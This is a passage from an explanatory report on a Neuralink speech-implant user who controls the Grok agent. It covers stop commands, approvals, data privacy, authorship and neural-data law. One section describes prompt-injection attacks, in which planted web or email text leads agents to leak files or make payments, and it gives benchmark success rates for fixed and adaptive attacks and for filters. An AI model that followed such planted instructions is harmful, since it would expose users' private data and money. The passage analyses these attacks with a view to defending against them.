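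The rule depends on people reading what they approve. A user who reads only half the requests catches only half the mistakes, which doubles the break-even point to 300 seconds. Frequent requests encourage people to approve without reading, so asking less often can make each check more effective.

Someone also has to decide which actions are irreversible. A fixed list of them is predictable but misses cases such as "Save", which looks harmless but can overwrite the only copy of a document. Grok Bot, made by SpaceXSI (formerly SpaceXAI), also uses its Auto Review model to check actions. A model can recognise when "Save" is dangerous, but it can make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews.

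### Stopping the agent

A user who says "Hey Neuralink, stop" would rely on the same detector and decoder that may have caused the problem. The system could improve on this by dropping the wake phrase while the agent is working and responding to "stop" alone. The threshold for detecting it should be low, because a false stop only pauses the task, while a missed one may let an email go out.

The six-command speech BCI from 2023 made 0.19 false detections a minute. At that rate, if a sixth of the false detections were "stop", the agent would pause by mistake about once every half hour of work, which is annoying but tolerable.

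A stop command also takes time to register, about 1.2 seconds after the end of a word with that BCI. In about 30% of cases, an agent that acts every four seconds would complete another action in that time. A short delay before irreversible actions would help, like the few seconds some email programs give a sender to take a message back.

None of this works if speech decoding fails completely, for example because the implant's battery runs out. The user then needs a way to stop the agent without using speech.

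| Way to stop the agent | When it works | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | While speech decoding works | Occasional false pauses |
| A click from an attempted hand squeeze | While the implant is connected | Separate calibration |
| An eye tracker or a switch worked by another muscle | Even if the implant fails | More equipment, which may stop being usable as ALS advances |
| Automatic pause when the implant disconnects | When the connection drops | Long tasks halt whenever it does |
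| A carer using the mouse | When the carer is nearby | Less independence and privacy |

The automatic pause is the most important of these because it needs no action from someone who may have just lost their only means of acting. It would interrupt less work if the agent could keep reading and collecting information while disconnected, and wait only before irreversible steps.

### When the agent misreads a correct request

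Even if the decoder gets every word right, the agent may do the wrong thing. If a user says "cancel my appointment on Friday" and the calendar shows two that day, the agent has to ask or guess. Answering a question takes the user a few seconds, while a wrong guess could cancel a specialist appointment that took months to get. Someone who finds speaking tiring has good reason to keep commands short, and short commands leave more of these choices to the agent.

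Short commands may also make the agent less secure. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or email for an agent to do something its user never asked for, such as sending private files to a stranger. This can work because the same model processes both the user's request and the page, and it may mistake the planted text for part of the request. The user may see nothing unusual on the page.

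*AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defences against these attacks, reports that they succeed more often when the user delegates more. In its banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash model succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the user specified everything. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the same pattern generally held in other kinds of task. "Deal with this bill" is therefore riskier than a command that gives the payee and the amount. Ten extra words would take about eight seconds at 75 words a minute, which is a reasonable delay when money is involved.

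### How often planted instructions work

The measurements from 2026 range from zero to more than 95%, mainly because the researchers tested different models and gave attackers different amounts of freedom.

In a public competition, attackers succeeded in 3.13% of their attempts on agents that operate computers, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). They succeeded in 16.2% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% against Claude Opus 4.5.

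*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports that none of 140 multi-step attacks on browser agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded. With a sample of that size, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.6%. Earlier papers had reported rates of 42–98%. Saban attributes most of the difference to the fact that earlier researchers optimised the planted text by machine, while Saban used handwritten templates. Many of the older headline figures also came from retired models, or from the weakest model in each test.

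A later paper, *BrowseSafe++* (2026), supports the explanation about optimised text. It tested seven agents with fixed instructions and then with instructions revised in response to each agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts per task. The table gives the success rates for four of the agents, including a separate figure for attacks meant to change something in an application.

| Model | Fixed instructions | Revised instructions | Revised, aimed at changing something |
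|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 29% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 93% | 84% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were much better at resisting attempts to make them change something than attempts to alter their answers. For most users this is preferable to the reverse, since a wrong answer does less immediate damage than a wrong payment. But asking users to approve payments doesn't protect them against false answers, and a user who relies on the agent to read a page may never see the original.

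None of these figures measures Neuralink's prototype, and newer models may do better. Good browser results may not carry over to other work. Saban reports that models that resisted every browser attack failed up to 100% of the time in a test of coding agents. Grok Bot can run commands on the user's own computer with permission, so testing only its browsing would miss an important part of the risk.

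Even if an agent had only a 2% chance of following each planted instruction it met, meeting one a week would give it a 65% chance of following at least one in a year.

Filters that look for planted instructions can make an agent much worse at ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* reports that one such filter, PIGuard, stopped every fixed attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro but cut the agent's success at ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%. Revised attacks still got through 8.2% of the time.

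Limiting what the agent can access is a less burdensome safeguard. An agent that plays videos doesn't need access to a bank account, and without that access it can't empty the account, even if a web page contains instructions to do so. This requires extra setup, and the user must give another approval whenever a task needs access to something new. A carer could help with the setup but would then learn which accounts the user has.

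### Where the recordings and commands go

Since Grok probably gets text and pictures of the screen but no brain activity, its maker and Neuralink hold different data under different documents.

| Data | Likely recipient | Document that probably governs it |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of brain activity | Neuralink | The trial's consent form |
| Decoded conversation | Neuralink, if it leaves the user's devices | The trial's consent form |
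| The task after the wake phrase | Neuralink's software, then Grok's maker | The consent form and Grok's terms |
| Pictures of the screen | Grok's maker | Grok's terms |

Neuralink keeps recordings, since it trained its recent calibration models on more than 50,000 hours of them. Its rivals Synchron and Paradromics exclude clinical trials from their public privacy policies and leave the rules for trial data to the trial protocols and consent forms. If Neuralink does the same, Kenneth Shock's rights depend mostly on what he signed for VOICE.

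Companies rarely publish consent forms during a trial. The public does not know how long Neuralink keeps VOICE recordings, whether it stores the decoded sentences, or whether the consent form names Grok's maker as a recipient. The retention period matters more for recordings than for text because a better decoder might one day find words in an old recording that today's software misses.

#### The terms for Grok

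What Grok's maker may do with a command depends on whose account the engineers used. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* covers businesses that connect their own software to Grok, and consumers have separate terms. Under a privacy policy from xAI (2024), since replaced, agreements with business customers governed the content from their software. If that is still the case and Neuralink used a business account, Shock would have to ask Neuralink what happens to his commands.

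On a consumer account, he would have more of the choice himself. The company's privacy policy, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, counts prompts, files, images and audio as user content. A July 2026 version, preserved in ConductAtlas' *User content used for model training* (2026), allowed the company to use content to develop its service and conduct research. Logged-in users could choose whether it trained models on their content, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. The company revised the policy in October, so these clauses may have changed. Stanford's report scored xAI zero for how it told people that it used their data to build models.

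SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* for consumers also let the company import data from X when a user signs in through it. This data includes the user's profile, location information and post history, as well as posts from protected accounts that the user can view. A request decoded from someone's brain could end up in the same account as years of their social media activity.

Tesla, another of Musk's companies, has already put Grok in its cars. It told drivers that xAI would process their conversations securely, and that the conversations would be anonymous and not linked to a vehicle (Fortune, 2025). According to the same article, xAI's policy allowed sharing with "related companies". These presumably now include other parts of SpaceX, but it is less clear whether they include Neuralink, which Musk controls separately.

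Anonymity would protect a VOICE participant much less than a Tesla driver because the study has only six planned participants. A command such as "call my wife," followed by her name, would identify one of them even without an account number. Screenshots may also show messages from friends and doctors who never agreed to share them.

#### Keeping private speech out

A wake phrase protects privacy only if the software checks for it before anything leaves the user's devices. Neuralink could run the check on the phone or computer, send Grok only the words after the phrase, and show the user a list of everything it has sent. Stanford's test of an unlocking phrase suggests that this kind of check can work. A false activation would still send a private sentence to another company, though, and stopping the agent would not retrieve it.

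Deleting everything else would offer stronger protection, but the user might then have to spend more time on calibration. Casey Harrell's decoder stayed accurate partly because it retrained itself on sentences he had confirmed. The software could keep confirmed sentences on the user's own device, which would preserve most of the benefit without giving a company a transcript.

An agent with no record of earlier conversation would also struggle to interpret "reply to her", so the user would have to give the name each time. Keeping a family argument off a server seems worth that small inconvenience.

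### Whose act is it?

Brad Smith's use of Grok to draft his posts raised a question about authorship, which becomes harder when an agent also sends the message. In a 2017 *Nature* article, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, the philosopher Sara Goering and colleagues warned that if software shortened the path from intention to action, perhaps by completing the action, people might behave in ways they "struggle to claim as their own". An agent that turns six words into a long email completes the user's action in roughly this way.

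The opposing case starts from how little control many people with paralysis have now. Willett, who works on Stanford's speech BCIs, quotes Jean-Dominique Bauby, who dictated a memoir by blinking after a stroke: "my communication system disqualifies repartee". Being unable to reply in time is also a loss of agency. In Neuralink's 2024 update on its first trial, Noland Arbaugh said his implant let him "do things on my own again without needing my family". He was controlling every click himself, so his remark supports the implant more than an agent, but an agent could give the same kind of independence to someone with poor cursor control.

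Human helpers change people's words too. Before his implant, Harrell mostly talked through people experienced in interpreting his speech, and a carer who writes an email for someone chooses much of the wording. An agent may interfere less than a carer does. The user can also keep the message private from the carer, but has to show it to a company.

Willett says BCI designers must take care to protect user agency, but calls this "a solvable engineering problem". He was writing about communication BCIs in general, and he is probably right about control over what leaves the brain, because engineers can measure how often a system produces output against the user's wishes and reduce that rate.

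Authorship is harder to measure. Suppose an agent drafts a polite email and the user approves it because rewriting it would take five minutes. The approval shows that the email was acceptable, but not that the user would have written a similar one. Faster editing would make approval more meaningful, but it wouldn't settle how much of a message a person has to write before it counts as theirs. People who use AI without an implant disagree about that too.

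In Harrell's home study, he rated his decoded sentences by how well they matched what he meant. Researchers could collect similar evidence by asking agent users to rate finished tasks the same way and to say which details they would have chosen differently with more time. If users often said they would have done the same thing themselves, that would address much of the worry.

Labelling agent-written messages would be more honest to their recipients. But it would mark a disabled person's email as artificial while other senders use the same models without saying so. A fair rule would either apply to everyone or leave the choice to the user, as Neuralink's engineers did by making the greeting for phone calls optional.

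As with Smith's posts, responsibility also depends on what the user had a chance to see. It would be unfair to hold someone to a purchase that began with a false activation and went through without a check. A log of the decoded text and the user's approvals could show what happened, but it would also be a detailed record of the user's day.

### The rules as of December 2026

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has not approved the N1 for sale. On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the agency had allowed it to start LINK, its first pivotal trial, which is a trial large and rigorous enough to support an application to sell the device. In *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, Silverman stresses that permission for a trial is different from approval of the implant, and that even a successful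 trial would not automatically lead to approval.

#### Is the agent part of the device?

Neuralink's *PRIME Study Brochure* (2023), written for its first trial, lists the implant, the surgical robot and the N1 User App as the items under study. It describes computers as external devices that the participant controls. Grok is outside the medical device under that description, like a web browser that a participant opens with the cursor. The software that recognises "Hey Neuralink" is probably part of the medical device, because it processes brain activity.

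The regulated device could arguably include the agent. US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use and includes components and accessories, so the FDA would have more reason to count the agent if Neuralink sold it as part of its treatment for paralysis. When a product mixes medical and ordinary functions, FDA policy is generally to leave the ordinary function alone, but the agency can examine how it affects the medical one. For example, it could examine whether the agent kept the user from getting back to the speech decoder.

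The answer would affect how quickly Neuralink can change the software. FDA rules generally require advance approval for significant changes to an experimental device, but a company can make some smaller design changes and notify the agency within five working days. During the hackathon, Shock used code that engineers had written that morning. Reports don't mention whether Neuralink treated the new features as changes to the device.

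An agent could also make a trial's results harder to interpret. If LINK participants used one to complete computer tasks, a better score might come from a new version of the AI model rather than the implant. Researchers could avoid this by testing people without the agent, or by using the same version of the model throughout.

#### Neural data in state and federal law

By October 2025 four states, California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana, had passed laws that mention neural data. Colorado's law, from April 2024, defines neural data as information that comes from measuring a person's nervous system activity and that a device can process. The law protects it as a type of "biological data", which covers only data that someone uses or intends to use for identification, according to the law firm Cooley (2025). Neuralink's decoder uses Shock's brain activity to work out what he wants to say,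 and the company already knows who he is. A company in that position could argue that the protection doesn't apply.

Montana's law is more relevant to an agent. As Cooley summarises it, a company needs a person's express consent to collect neural data and a separate express consent to pass it on. It must also publish how it stores, shares and deletes the data. Sending a command to Grok's maker might therefore require its own consent, but only if a decoded command such as "open YouTube" still counts as neural data. If it doesn't, the law would protect the spike counts but not the command decoded from them, even though far more people can understand the command.

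These laws may give little protection to participants in VOICE. Colorado's privacy law, for example, exempts data from research that follows the federal rules for human subjects, so participants depend on their consent forms and on the ethics boards that review trials. State law would matter more if Neuralink began selling the implant. HIPAA, the main federal health-privacy law, covers hospitals and insurers but generally not a technology company that receives a command directly from a user.

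In September 2025, Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey proposed the MIND Act, a federal bill that would direct the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, to study how companies use neural data and to recommend rules. The bill would not itself give a BCI user the right to have a recording deleted.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. Under it, governments should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought and require informed consent. It also covers other data that can reveal a person's mental state, so it fits decoded text better than a law limited to nerve signals. The recommendation is not binding, and the United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.
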